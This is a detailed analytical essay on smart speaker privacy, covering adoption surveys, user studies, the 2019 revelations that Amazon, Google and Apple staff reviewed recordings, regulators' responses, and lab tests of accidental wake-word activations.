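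Counts also differ in what they include. *39 Million Smart Speaker Reach Among U.S. Adults Says Edison* (2018), from the industry news site Voicebot, added children to the same 39 million adults for a total of more than 50 million people. NPR and Edison also estimated that the number of speakers in American homes rose from 66.7 million to 118.5 million during 2018. Statista reports that Amazon alone had shipped more than 100 million Echo devices by early 2019. Shipments are a poor guide to use because they include speakers that are still in warehouses, unused or thrown away.

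NPR had a stake in the subject because it was the default provider of news briefings on Alexa when the Echo launched. Edison Research (2018) quoted its own senior vice president, Tom Webster, calling smart speakers "truly the new radio". Both are reasons to be wary of the partners' enthusiasm, but probably not of the answers to a simple question about ownership.

### Whether the incidents slowed adoption

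None of the incidents had a visible effect on these figures. Ownership more than doubled in 2017, the year that began with the dispute over Bates's recordings. In the holiday season after the Home Mini fault, 7% of Americans acquired a smart speaker. In the season after the Portland incident, 8% did, according to Edison Research's *Fifty-three million U.S. Adults now own at least one Smart Speaker*. The German case can't be tested this way because it became public on 20 December 2018, when most people had finished their Christmas shopping, and because the surveys covered only the United States.

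About 22 million adults became owners in 2017, but only 14 million did in 2018, the year of the Portland recording. The surveys were small, so the difference could be chance. If the slowdown was real, it may simply be that fewer keen buyers were left.

People who already owned a speaker kept buying more. The share of owners with three or more rose from 17% to 30% during 2018, while the share with just one fell from 62% to 48%. This is better evidence of acceptance than the total, because these buyers had already lived with the device. But only current owners were asked, so the figures leave out anyone who had thrown theirs away.

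Falling prices could also have hidden a scandal's effect on sales. About six weeks after the Home Mini fault, Black Friday discounts took the speaker below $30, according to TechRadar's *The rise of the smart speaker*. Sales can rise during such discounts even if a scandal puts off many buyers, and the figures do not show how many more speakers Google would have sold without it. A better test would compare weekly sales of each brand before and after each story. If the Home Mini fault had worried people about Google in particular, some should have switched to the Echo.

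At the end of 2018, almost four in five American adults still did not own a smart speaker. The ownership surveys do not show how many of them had refused one over privacy and how many just didn't want one, so the growth in ownership does not show that early privacy concerns were "quickly cast aside", as Statista claimed. Android Police, which was not hostile to the devices, thought that many people were already avoiding them for privacy reasons.

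People can also own a speaker without accepting it. In the December 2018 survey, 16% of owners said they never used theirs. Danielle unplugged every Alexa device in her house, but a survey could still have counted her as an owner.

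## Why people bought or refused smart speakers, 2017–2019

When Voicebot asked Americans in 2018 and 2019 why they had no smart speaker, the most common answers were that they weren't interested, had no opinion, or found a smartphone sufficient (*Privacy concerns rise significantly as 1 in 3 consumers cite it*, 2020). Privacy came a distant fourth in 2018 and rose in 2019, but stayed outside the top three.

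Most people without a smart speaker were probably indifferent to the devices rather than afraid of them. University researchers asked more probing questions of much smaller groups, so their studies are better evidence of how people reasoned than of how common that reasoning was.

### What buyers wanted and what put others off

*Alexa, Are You Listening?* (Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub, 2018) compared 17 people who used a smart speaker with 17 who had considered one and decided against it. For a week in July 2017, the users kept a diary of when they used the speaker, when they thought of using it but didn't, and when it was activated by accident. The researchers interviewed the users at home after that week, and the non-users on the University of Michigan campus. The recruitment notices did not mention privacy, and the interviewers gave people a chance to bring it up before asking about it.

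Users mostly wanted the convenience of playing music, checking the weather or controlling the lights hands-free. Eleven also liked being early adopters, and two of these bought a speaker on impulse without fully understanding what it was. Six said they would not have paid full price, which supports the suspicion that discounts helped sales through the bad publicity of 2017 and 2018. Fifteen put a speaker in one of the busiest parts of the home, where it would pick up their voices best. None mentioned privacy when explaining their choice of location.

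Nine of the 17 non-users did not think a speaker would be useful enough. The other eight refused because of privacy or security concerns. Most did not trust the companies to keep to their terms of service, which the companies could change at any time. Two trusted the companies to record only commands but doubted that they could keep hackers out.

One of the eight pointed out that a phone could listen too, but felt they had to have a phone and could easily do without a speaker. Being optional helped the Echo avoid a revolt like the one Microsoft faced over Kinect, but it also made the Echo easy to refuse. Another of the eight had argued passionately against the devices but thought they might accept a free one.

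The researchers left out anyone whose main reason for not buying was price, and everyone in the study lived near one university, so eight out of 17 can't be used to estimate how many Americans refused over privacy. Voicebot's ranking is a better guide to non-owners in general. The two results are compatible if privacy mattered most to people who had considered buying a speaker.

### How owners explained their lack of worry

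Most of the users Lau and colleagues interviewed were not worried about privacy, usually for one of two reasons. Some said they had nothing to hide or were too dull to spy on. Others said a company could not record everything because doing so would take too much storage and computing power.

Both explanations are weak. The researchers pointed out that a company can record some people without recording everyone, and dull requests later helped strangers identify the man in the 2018 German data leak.

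Eleven users said that they had traded some privacy for convenience, or would be willing to. Only two of the eleven had weighed the risks, and those two were also the most resigned to losing their privacy. Five other users avoided thinking about the subject. "I'm afraid to dig too much into it," one of them said. The remaining user had never connected the speaker with privacy until the interview.

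Some buyers had accepted the company's use of their data, but others had never considered it, so buying a speaker was weak evidence of acceptance.

### What owners did not know

If some owners were calm because they were uninformed, learning more should have worried them. In *What's up with Privacy?*, Manikonda, Deotale and Kambhampati (2017) tested this with 51 students, nearly all of whom used an Echo at home. The students rated their privacy concern from 1 to 5. The researchers then asked whether they knew that the device was always listening, told those who did not, and asked for a second rating.

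Ten students had not known this. Five of them became more concerned when they learned of it, in some cases moving from 1 to 3 or from 2 to 5. These five had also not known that they could mute the microphone.

This result depends on about five people. The study had no comparison group, and asking people about privacy twice in a few minutes may make their second answers higher regardless of what they learn in between. The sample was also unusual because 45 of the students were men and all but two were aged 18 to 20. A more informative finding is probably that four in five of these students, who were studying science and technology, already knew that the speaker was always listening. About 69% of the whole group had some privacy concern. The paper's summary wrongly gives this figure as the share worried about hacking, which was 16%.

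Manikonda and colleagues also analysed more than 37,000 online reviews of the Echo and Google Home. Privacy complaints about the Echo became more common from December 2016, when the Arkansas murder investigation was in the news. In May 2017, one customer wrote that they had returned their Echo, and mentioned subpoenas for Echo records. The timing could be partly a coincidence, since many people get an Echo at Christmas and review it soon after. But the case evidently put off at least a few owners, even though national ownership kept rising.

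A larger study, *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues, 2019), examined what owners knew about the recordings that companies kept. In February 2019, the researchers surveyed 116 American owners of Amazon and Google speakers, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants installed a browser extension that fetched their saved recordings from the company and presented five at random, and they answered questions about each one. The researchers had no access to the audio.

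Only 48% of participants knew that the company kept their recordings indefinitely, while 41% thought it kept them for a limited time, 4% thought it did not keep them at all, and the rest weren't sure. More than half did not know they could review their past recordings online, and only about a quarter knew they could delete them there. One parent was "kind of shocked to hear my son's voice in the recording".

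Participants judged more than 10% of the recordings unintentional, even though the extension had already filtered out those the assistant had marked as mistakes. The median participant had about 1,850 recordings and had owned the speaker for 14 months, which works out to very roughly a dozen accidental recordings a month. That is several times the two or three false wakes per device that the Washington court later estimated. Households with several speakers may explain part of the gap, and some of the noise clips may have followed a real wake word.

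### Why the mute button went unused

Eleven of the 17 users in the Michigan study knew what the mute button did. Three had never noticed it, and three knew about it but did not understand what it did. One of them assumed it silenced the speaker, like the mute button on a television remote.

Only two people used it, and one of those was trying to stop a child from playing with the speaker. Users gave Lau and colleagues two main reasons for leaving it alone:

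- It was inconvenient. People had bought the speaker so that they could talk to it from across the room, and they had to walk over to it to press the button.
- They did not trust it. Asked how they would stop the speaker listening, nine thought first of unplugging it. One explained that she understood how electricity worked but not what the button was doing.

Amazon says the Echo's mute button cuts power to the microphones. If so, pressing it is about as effective as unplugging the device. But owners can't easily check this, because the speaker could show a red light and stop answering while its microphones were still on.

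*Blackout and Obfuscator* (Chandrasekaran, Linden and colleagues, 2018) compared the mute button with two remote-controlled devices during visits to 24 households. One device cut the speaker's power at the socket, and the other, hidden in a candle holder filled with sand, jammed its microphones with ultrasound. All participants found the mute button the least convenient of the three. They also trusted the add-ons more than the button, but said they would trust them less if the speaker's manufacturer made them. However, participants tried the devices during a single visit, after the interviewer had asked about trust and privacy incidents, and perhaps few would have kept using a jammer for a year.

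Owners also made little use of the voice history, which makers offer as a privacy control, to protect their privacy. All but two of the Michigan users knew about it, but only one had ever deleted anything. Eleven looked at it for amusement or out of curiosity. Two owners used it to listen to bystanders. One checked what house sitters had been asking the speaker, and the other replayed their children's old requests, which they thought of as something like baby pictures.

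In a survey by Malkin and colleagues, about 8% of participants had ever deleted a recording. Most of those who knew how but had not done so said nothing needed deleting. Fewer than one in five participants had taken any step to protect their privacy from the speaker. The most common step was muting or unplugging it, which 8% mentioned.

By contrast, 47% of the students in the 2017 survey said that they muted their microphones. The way the researchers asked probably explains much of the gap. The students answered a direct question about muting in the middle of a survey about privacy, whereas the owners in 2019 had to think of their own examples and could easily forget some. The Michigan diaries are the closest of the three to a record of behaviour, and none of them mentioned any steps taken for privacy. Ordinary use of the mute button was probably nearer to the low figures.

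Some of the Michigan users still wanted to mute the speaker by voice, or to have something like a browser's private mode. *More than Smart Speakers* (2019) reports that users held back from shopping by voice because of security and privacy concerns.

In the 2019 survey, 78% of participants said they would probably turn on automatic deletion if the company offered it, though the researchers warned that people may overestimate what they would do. Google introduced such a setting soon after the survey, but customers had to turn it on, and the shortest period before deletion was three months. Almost half of the participants had wanted a shorter period.

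### Which uses of a recording owners accepted

For each recording, Malkin and colleagues asked participants how long the company should be able to keep it. Participants would have accepted a week for 91% of the recordings and a year for 58%. When asked for a general rule, nearly two thirds chose a fixed period, with a median of 28 days. A quarter were happy for the company to keep recordings until the user deleted them, which was the policy at the time, and about one in ten would let the company decide.

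The researchers also asked about different uses of the same recordings.

| What the company might do with the recording | Share of recordings for which participants found it unacceptable |
|---|---|
| Have a computer check the assistant's quality | 15% |
| Have an employee check the assistant's quality | 31% |
| Keep the recording forever | 47% |
| Use it for the company's own promotional offers | 49% |
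| Use it for features from other companies | 50% |
| Use it for other companies' promotional offers | 65% |

According to the paper's introduction, participants rejected permanent storage for over half of the recordings, but the figure in its results is the 47% shown here. Participants answered the question about employees before news reports revealed that people were listening.

Participants gave almost the same answers about advertising and other companies when the researchers asked about using only the transcript instead of the audio. Google's advertising rules are looser for text than for audio, but these owners did not seem to consider text less private.

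Most participants thought their recordings were trivial. One said that anyone who went through them would "get bored to death". It is not obvious at first why participants would object to who used something as dull as a song request.

Nissenbaum's (2004) theory of contextual integrity, set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, holds that information should move in ways that fit the norms of the setting it comes from. Under this theory, people lose privacy when information about them leaves that setting and its norms no longer govern it, even if the information is neither secret nor embarrassing. A patient can tell a doctor about an illness without losing privacy, but loses privacy if the patient's employer receives the same facts.

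In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) describes each movement of information by five features: who it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the conditions under which it moves. Changing any of these can break a norm.

Suppose someone asks an Echo for a song, and Amazon uses the recording to play it. If Amazon then uses the recording to choose an advertisement, only the purpose has changed. Participants objected to that use for 49% of recordings, and the share rose to 65% when another company would get the recording for its own advertising. The request is equally innocuous in each case, so an owner can consistently say they have nothing to hide and still object to the recording being used to sell them things.

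Nissenbaum's theory also gives reason to doubt the way the Michigan users described their bargain. Under the theory, someone who asks Alexa about the weather gives up no privacy, because sending the question to Amazon is an appropriate way to get an answer. This seems right about the request itself, but it would not justify recording people when the speaker wakes by mistake, or keeping recordings for years.

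*Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on a larger scale. The researchers combined eight kinds of device, including a personal assistant such as the Echo, with various recipients, types of information and conditions to produce 3,840 information flows. They had 1,731 American adults rate how acceptable these flows were. On average, respondents disapproved of sending data outside the home unless the owner had consented. Advertising and indefinite storage were among the least acceptable conditions, much as in the later survey of speaker owners. But every question was about the device's owner, so the results do not show what people thought about data on children, partners or guests.

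Using surveys this way is difficult because they measure what people find acceptable at the time, and smart speakers were so new that the norms may not have settled. People may come to accept a practice as they get used to it. The theory explains the objections of 2019 quite well, but those objections may not have lasted.

### Concern in a national sample

All of these studies relied on volunteers. A survey described in Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2019) is much better evidence about the country as a whole, because Pew, a nonpartisan polling organisation, recruits its panel at random. Pew questioned 4,272 American adults between 3 and 17 June 2019.

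A quarter of the people Pew Research Center surveyed had a smart speaker at home. The share was 34% in households with incomes of at least $75,000 and 15% in those below $30,000. Of the 1,067 people with a speaker, 54% were very (14%) or somewhat (40%) concerned about how much data it collected about them. Another 36% were not too concerned, and 10% were not concerned at all.

Only 28% of the owners who listened to their own recordings in February reported ever having a privacy concern about their speaker. The difference has several likely causes. "Somewhat concerned" is an easy answer to choose, while the earlier survey asked for a yes or a no. People who are wary about privacy may also refuse to install a browser extension that reads their Amazon or Google account.

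The two surveys also counted different people as owners. The February study accepted only people who could control the speaker. Pew asked whether there was a speaker in the home, so its count of owners included partners and adult children who may never have wanted one. Early research rarely covered the views of such people. Meng, Keküllüoğlu and Vaniea (2021), in *Owning and sharing*, later interviewed nine visitors to homes with speakers as well as ten people who lived with one.

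In Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2019), 79% of adults were concerned about how companies in general used their data, including 36% who were very concerned, so the 54% does not show a special fear of smart speakers. Speaker owners may be less anxious about data than other people, since some of the most anxious had presumably refused to have one.

In a small experiment, Pew also asked about half of the owners whether they would like their speaker to take better account of their interests, and 42% said yes. It asked the rest the same question but added that the speaker might need to collect more personal information, and 33% said yes. Mentioning data collection discouraged some owners, but most did not want the extra personalisation in either case.

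Pew also asked roughly half of its full sample, including people without a smart speaker, whether it was acceptable for the makers of smart speakers to share customers' recordings with police to help criminal investigations. Of those asked, 49% called it unacceptable, 25% acceptable and 25% were not sure.

Pew asked the other half of the sample about DNA-testing companies that share customers' genetic data to help solve crimes, and 48% found that acceptable while 33% did not. Unwillingness to help the police therefore does not fully explain the answers about speakers. Respondents may have thought of DNA as evidence about a crime and of a speaker's recordings as private life at home, though Pew did not ask for their reasons. The question about speakers did not mention a warrant, so the survey does not show what people would have thought of the Bates case, in which the police had one.

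## The 2019 reports of people listening to recordings

In February 2019, Malkin and colleagues asked speaker owners how they would feel about an employee checking their recordings. Few of those owners can have known that employees already did. Between April and July, journalists reported that people were reviewing recordings at Amazon, then Google, then Apple. All three companies had changed their policies by the end of September.

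### Amazon, April 2019

Bloomberg published the first report on 10 April, and the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reprinted it as *Humans listen to Alexa's chats* (2019). It relied on seven people who had worked on Alexa's review programme and signed non-disclosure agreements. They described thousands of employees and contractors, in places including Boston, Costa Rica, India and Romania, who transcribed recordings and noted what customers had meant. Two workers in Bucharest said a reviewer might handle 1,000 clips in a nine-hour shift.

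Most of the work was dull. One worker in Boston searched for clips containing "Taylor Swift" and labelled them as references to the singer. But reviewers also heard a woman singing in the shower and a child screaming for help, and two believed they had heard a sexual assault. They shared clips in internal chat rooms when they couldn't make out a word, and sometimes because a clip was funny. Amazon said it had procedures for distressing recordings, but two employees in Romania said that when they asked for guidance, they were told it wasn't Amazon's job to interfere.

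Amazon called the sample "extremely small", which could still mean a very large number of clips. If 1,000 reviewers each checked 500 clips a day, they would cover about ten million a month, less than 1% of the billions of requests Alexa was handling.

The company also said that reviewers had no "direct access" to information identifying a customer. A screenshot seen by Bloomberg paired recordings with a first name, an account number and the device's serial number, but no surname or address. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Amazon's Alexa Team Can Access Users' Home Addresses* (2019) reported that team members could still find customers' homes indirectly. In a demonstration, a team member pasted a customer's stored coordinates into Google Maps and in less than a minute found what appeared to be a picture of the house, with its address.

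A smaller group of workers could see the addresses and phone numbers that customers had entered in the Alexa app, and the contacts of those who had shared them. Amazon gave them this access so that if someone said "Send a message to Laura", a reviewer could check the contact list to see how Laura spelled her name. Bloomberg found no sign that anyone had used the data to track a customer down. After the first report, some reviewers found that they could no longer open the tools that showed this data, so Amazon evidently thought it could manage with less access.

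Before April, Amazon told customers on its website that it used their requests "to train our speech recognition and natural language understanding systems", without mentioning that people were involved. Customers could refuse to let Amazon use their recordings to develop new features, but the company said its staff might still review those recordings by hand.

### Google, July 2019

After the Amazon story, a man who worked for a Google subcontractor showed reporters at the Flemish public broadcaster VRT the system that reviewers used. For VRT NWS's *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room*, the reporters listened to more than a thousand clips from Google Home speakers and the Assistant phone app. This is the best evidence in any of the three cases, because the reporters heard the audio themselves and played some of it to the people in it. One man recognised his own voice,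 and a couple from Waasmunster recognised their son and grandchild.

In 153 of the clips, nobody had clearly said "Okay Google". These included conversations in bedrooms, parents talking with their children, arguments and business calls. VRT did not say how its source had chosen the clips, so the clips can't be used to estimate how often speakers activate by mistake. One reviewer had transcribed a recording of a woman in distress. VRT's sources knew of no clear guidelines for such cases, only for account numbers and passwords.

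Google replaced the user's name on each clip with a serial number, but speakers could still be identified. Some mentioned their own addresses, which is how VRT found them. Reviewers also had to look up unfamiliar names on Google or Facebook to get the spelling right, and often discovered who was speaking. Strangers had identified the man in the 2018 German data leak in much the same way.

Google confirmed in *More information about our processes to safeguard speech data* that "language experts" reviewed around 0.2% of audio clips, and it promised to act against the reviewer who had leaked clips. It said it told reviewers to transcribe only speech directed at Google and to leave out background conversation, but reviewers had to listen to a clip to find out whether anyone was talking to Google.

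The 0.2% was a share of clips, not of customers. The median owner in the February survey had about 1,850 saved recordings. If reviewers had picked clips at random, they would have heard about four of that owner's, and the chance that they had heard none would be 0.998^1850, or about 2.5%. Google instead sent reviewers commands that were difficult for its software, so some customers must have had many more clips reviewed than others. Still, the low percentage gave a long-standing customer with storage switched on little reason to assume that no one had heard their recordings.

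Google had told customers in its terms that it stored what they said, but not that people might listen to it. In a Dutch video made to correct misconceptions, Google employees had assured viewers that they were not being eavesdropped on. Google presumably meant that the speaker did not record all the time, but many viewers would have understood it to mean that nobody was listening.

### Apple, July 2019

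Bloomberg had already mentioned in April that people checked Siri's interpretation of requests, so the Guardian's report in late July mainly revealed what reviewers were hearing. Its source was an anonymous employee of an Apple contractor. According to Security Today's *Apple Contractors Regularly Overhear Confidential Conversations Through Siri Whistleblower Says* (2019), the employee's job was to transcribe a sample of recordings and grade Siri's responses. The employee said reviewers regularly heard medical conversations, drug deals and people having sex.

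Accidental activations were most common on the HomePod and the Apple Watch. According to VentureBeat's *Apple Siri contractors often hear up to 30 seconds of accidental recordings*, the sound of a zip, the word "Syria" or raising a Watch at a certain angle could wake Siri. The resulting recordings could last up to 30 seconds, long enough for a listener to follow a conversation.

Engadget's *Apple contractors frequently hear sensitive info in Siri recordings* (2019) reported that Apple sampled less than 1% of daily Siri activations. Apple later put the figure at less than 0.2% of requests. Some recordings came with the user's location, contact details and app data. According to AppleInsider's *Siri 'whistleblower' details drug deals & sex heard during manual reviews*, the contractor's employee thought it would not be difficult to identify people, especially when an accidental recording caught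 names and addresses, and said there was no procedure for sensitive material.

Apple confirmed that contractors heard a small portion of recordings (Landi, 2019, *Apple contractors hear some user interactions with Siri*). The more disturbing details came from one person, but they closely match what VRT had heard for itself in Google's recordings. The report also led to a lawsuit, Lopez v. Apple, according to Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?*

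Apple had disclosed somewhat more than the others. It stated in a security white paper that reviewed recordings contained no personally identifiable information and that it kept them for six months under a random identifier. Few HomePod buyers read such papers, and those who did would not have expected the location and contact data that the Guardian's source described.

### Why assistants used human review

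A speech recogniser improves by learning from examples for which somebody has supplied the right answer. If a company trained it only on the recogniser's own transcripts, it would learn to repeat its mistakes. Amazon gives the example of a customer who asks for the weather in Austin and gets the forecast for Boston. A person who listens to the recording can correct the city, and the software can learn from the correction.

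Slang, accents and languages other than English cause many such errors. The software can mistake the French words "avec sa" for "Alexa", and the Spanish "hecho" for "Echo".

Google's help page on speech models says that human annotations usually produce a better model than machine annotations of the same amount of audio, because they are more accurate. It adds that machine annotations are easier to produce, so a model can be trained on more audio.

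False wakes are even harder to correct without a human listener. The detector that made the error can't be used to find it, and checking with a second model won't catch sounds that both models misclassify as the wake word. Someone then has to listen to the clip and note that nobody was addressing the device. Apple's reviewers had to judge, among other things, whether the user had meant to wake Siri. Amazon's reviewers also had to transcribe accidental recordings, as many as 100 a day each, according to one worker.

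To reduce accidental recordings, companies had to have strangers listen to some of them. This is awkward for the companies and also for critics of human review, because a complete ban could leave customers with speakers that keep activating by mistake.

Companies have alternatives to human review for some of the work. Google also trains models on people's own devices, so that only combined model updates leave the home, and on audio that stays in a server's memory for a few minutes, where nobody can hear it. But it still trains most of its speech models on stored audio, some of which people have annotated. Google was probably right to call human review critical to building speech technology, but that doesn't explain why it had to use recordings from customers who didn't know about the review.

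### Why the practice came as a shock

Most of the owners surveyed in February knew that companies stored their recordings. Florian Schaub, one of the researchers behind the Michigan interviews, told Bloomberg that people don't necessarily think of another human listening to what they say "in the intimacy of your home". He thought people had come to assume that the machines were "just doing magic machine learning". Phrases such as "train our speech recognition" encouraged that assumption.

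The February survey supports him, since participants objected about twice as often to an employee checking the assistant's quality as to a computer doing so. In Nissenbaum's terms, the recipient of the information had changed from a computer to a person.

Even so, owners did not object to an employee listening to more than two thirds of their recordings, most of which were ordinary requests. The 2019 reports described the recordings people would have been least willing to share, and reviewers who sometimes passed them round for amusement. Customers may also have felt deceived by what companies had not told them. I think the accidental recordings caused most of the damage, because Apple responded much more strongly to the Guardian's descriptions of them in July than to Bloomberg's mention in April that people reviewed Siri requests.

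Some owners had suspected that someone was listening. Two of Amazon's reviewers said that in the recordings they heard, people often asked their Echo, "Do you work for the NSA?" or "Alexa, is someone else listening to us?"

The evidence that people were shocked comes mainly from reporters, the people VRT tracked down, and experts such as Bavo Van den Heuvel, a security specialist who called VRT's findings shocking. It doesn't show what share of owners felt the same way.

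### Regulators and the companies' changes

Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Johannes Caspar, opened a procedure against Google under Article 66 of the GDPR, which lets an authority halt data processing when people's rights need urgent protection. This was apparently the first use of that power, according to the TechCrunch report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google ordered to halt human review of voice AI recordings*. Normally one national authority takes the lead on a company that operates across the EU. Caspar complained in his office's annual report, *28. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2019* (HmbBfDI, 2020), that this arrangement slowed enforcement against global companies. The urgency procedure let him act sooner, but for no more than three months.

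Accounts differ on whether Caspar had to order Google to stop the reviews. His office's annual report stated that it had prohibited them and that Google had complied. Despite its headline, The Local's *Germany orders Google to stop listening in on audio recordings* (2019) describes Google as suspending review across the EU before a formal order. Google said it had told Caspar's office on 26 July that it had already stopped. The news report is probably more exact because it cites a statement his office made at the time.

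More importantly, Hamburg set conditions for Google to resume. Users had to actively agree to the storage of their audio, and Google had to warn them about false wakes and recordings they might not notice. Caspar's office also pointed out that the danger extended to guests and other members of the household, who are not covered by the registered user's consent. European authorities agreed to write common guidelines, which the EDPB published in 2021. The guidelines require companies to inform users when they set up or first use an assistant, even on a device with no screen.

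Apple suspended review worldwide at the start of August. In *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019), published on 28 August, Apple apologised for not "fully living up to our high ideals". It planned to resume review in the autumn, keeping audio only from users who opted in and trying to delete accidental recordings. Only Apple employees, not contractors, would listen. This probably gave Apple tighter control over the recordings, though it may also have made another whistleblower less likely.

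These promises mostly concerned audio. Apple continued to use transcripts from everyone, including customers who had not opted in, and would keep them for up to six months, according to iClarified's *Apple Posts New Support Document on Siri Privacy and Grading* (2019). In May 2020 a Siri whistleblower publicly accused Apple of violating "fundamental rights", and the Irish regulator questioned the company about the recordings (news reports collected in OECD's *Apple's Siri AI Accused of Mass Privacy Violations by Whistleblower*, 2020).

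Google apologised in September in *Doing more to protect your privacy with the Assistant*. It said it had paused human transcription globally and would review existing users' audio only after they confirmed that they wanted the storage setting on. The setting would now mention human reviewers. Google also promised to delete most stored audio after a few months.

The default had not changed. In the original wording of its announcement, quoted by Gadgets 360, Google said that not keeping audio by default "has been the case" already. If so, people whose recordings reached VRT had presumably turned storage on at some point without learning that someone might listen. Asking them again was therefore a more important change than it might seem.

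Amazon did not pause its reviews. TechCrunch reported that on 2 August the company added a way to opt out, three menus deep in the Alexa app, and disclosed there that people might review recordings. Even so, this was better than the situation in April, when customers who refused to help develop new features could still have their recordings reviewed.

In 2019, the newspaper Welt am Sonntag reported that agency workers in Poland, some of them working from home, were transcribing German customers' requests to Alexa. Amazon confirmed that people could do the work at home but said its rules prohibited it in public places, according to DW's *Polish workers listen in on German Alexa users* (2019).

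### What each default left open to review

| Company | Review during August 2019 | Audio from a customer who did nothing after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Suspended worldwide | Not kept, so not open to review |
| Google | Paused | Not open to review |
| Amazon | Continued | Open to review |

The difference between an opt-in and an opt-out matters because few people change settings. In the February survey, 8% of respondents had ever deleted a recording. If the same share of customers changed this setting, an opt-in would leave the recordings of 8 customers in 100 open to review, while an opt-out would leave those of 92 open. Reviewers would hear only a small sample in either case.

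The real shares could be quite different. Google's direct question to existing users probably got more answers than Amazon's menu. But AIhub reported that only about 0.03% of Echo users had turned on a later option that kept their recordings on the device. The companies did not say how many customers they expected to opt in or out.

Amazon says that Alexa needs requests from a diverse range of customers to cope with different accents and dialects. An opt-in might not provide that range, because people who volunteer may not speak like everyone else. This is a reasonable argument for asking more customers to take part, but a weaker one for including them until they object, particularly when the explanation is in a menu that most of them will never open.

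### The policies in 2026

Amazon still uses human review. On its UK help page, as of April 2026, it says people check an "extremely small sample" of requests. In another current statement, it says customers can decide whether staff may manually review their recordings. Amazon presents this on both pages as a setting to manage, not as permission it must first obtain, so the 2019 opt-out appears to remain in place.

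Google says it collects audio for its speech models only with the user's "explicit consent", and human reviewers annotate a portion of it. That consent covers stored audio, while a separate setting covers the activity history from Gemini speakers.

Apple also still keeps audio opt-in, and it repeated in *Our longstanding privacy commitment with Siri* (2025) that it uses those recordings only to improve Siri. But it can now keep transcripts for two years, up from six months in 2019, and longer if its staff have reviewed them. Apple employees therefore seem able to read some requests from customers who never agreed to let anyone listen.

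## Tests of accidental recording and ad targeting, 2019–2023

The leaks of 2019 did not reliably show how often smart speakers recorded people by accident, or settle the suspicion that companies used what people said at home to choose the advertisements they saw. University researchers then ran experiments on both questions. They counted accidental activations by playing television to rows of speakers, and studied ad targeting by creating fictitious customers who each talked to Alexa about a single interest.

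### Playing television to speakers

In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) counted false wakes by playing Netflix shows, which gave them many hours of varied speech that they could repeat exactly. In Boston they put seven speakers in an insulated cabinet: a Google Home Mini, a HomePod, four Echo Dots from two generations, and an Invoke, which ran Microsoft's assistant Cortana. They played 134 hours from 12 series, including *The West Wing*, *Narcos* and *Gilmore Girls*, with just over a million words of dialogue, at about the volume of a casual conversation. They played everything twice, then did the same in London without the Invoke, for 536 hours in all.

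The researchers used a camera to detect the lights that come on when a speaker wakes. They ignored an activation if the subtitles showed that a character had said the wake word. They also monitored network traffic and checked the voice histories that Amazon and Google provide.

In Boston, the Invoke produced 54 different false wakes, an Echo Dot set to the wake word "Echo" produced 53, and the HomePod produced 51. For each device, that is about one for every two and a half hours of the 134 hours of television. The true rate was probably somewhat lower, because the 134 hours were played twice and the counts include false wakes from either playing.

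The paper's best-known figure, 0.95 false wakes an hour, is the highest rate for any combination of speaker and series. It came from an older Echo Dot set to the wake word "Echo" during *Riverdale*. The newer Echo Dot set to "Alexa" had no more than 0.18 false wakes an hour on any series.

TechRadar's *Your smart speaker could be listening in on your conversations by accident* reported that some speakers could activate by mistake up to 19 times a day. That figure came from preliminary results, which Dubois and colleagues later replaced after improving their analysis. In the final results, the worst speaker would activate by mistake about ten times during 24 hours of continuous television, though few households watch that much.

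Most false wakes were short, but on the HomePod and some of the older Echo Dots, half lasted at least four seconds. The longest tenth lasted at least ten seconds on the HomePod, nine seconds on the Google Home Mini and eight seconds on the older Echo Dot with the wake word set to "Echo". Ten seconds is enough time to say a couple of sentences, and the person talking may not know the speaker is on.

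The researchers found no secret wake words and no evidence that any speaker recorded constantly. For Amazon and Google speakers, the camera footage matched the voice history for at least 96% of false wakes. Four times, a speaker lit up but left no entry in the history, and in three of these cases the network traffic suggested that it had sent audio. The team thought this too rare to suggest secret recording. Owners who check the history should therefore find nearly all false wakes there, though HomePod and Invoke owners had no such list.

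Schönherr, Golla and colleagues ran a broader test in Germany, reported in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020). They placed 11 speakers from eight manufacturers about a metre from a loudspeaker in a soundproof room and taped a light sensor over each speaker's indicator light to detect when it woke. The audio came from television series, American news programmes, and recordings used to train and test speech-recognition software. They played thirteen 24-hour samples twice each and replayed the audio behind every apparent false wake ten times to confirm it. Two people then checked that nobody had said the wake word or a close variant such as "Alexander".

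The hours in the last column are simple division, and count each sample once.

| Wake word | Confirmed false wakes in 312 hours of audio | Roughly one every |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 198 | 1.6 hours |
| Alexa | 100 | 3 hours |
| Computer | 80 | 4 hours |
| Amazon | 67 | 5 hours |
| Echo | 43 | 7 hours |
| OK Google or Hey Google | 23 | 14 hours |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 35 hours |

The German study by Schönherr and colleagues and the Boston and London study both found that false wakes were common and that Cortana did badly. Schönherr and colleagues wrote that the other study confirmed their results, but the two disagree sharply about Apple. The HomePod was among the worst speakers in Boston and the best of the English-language speakers in Germany, with rates that differ by a factor of about 13. The German team discarded any false wake it could not reproduce, and Apple's were often hard to reproduce.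 The two teams also used different audio and probably different versions of Apple's software, so neither study is a good basis for choosing a brand.

### Why ordinary phrases wake a speaker

Phrases that woke the speakers often sound like the wake word, at least in hindsight. "A lesson" woke Alexa, "commuter" woke a speaker set to "Computer", "OK, cool" woke a Google speaker, and "a city" woke Siri. Dubois and colleagues found that "I" followed by a k or s sound could wake Alexa, as in "I care about" or "I messed up".

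To find out which similarities mattered, Schönherr and colleagues had ten synthetic voices read 50,000 English words to the speakers, and recorded 826 cases in which a word woke one. They then looked for a formula that would predict such words, and adapted a standard measure of how many changes turn one string of sounds into another:

L = (s·S + d·D + i·I) / N

S is the number of sounds a phrase replaces in the wake word, D the number it leaves out, I the number it adds, and N the number of sounds in the wake word. The weights s, d and i set how much each kind of change matters. A phrase with a low L should be easy to mistake for the wake word.

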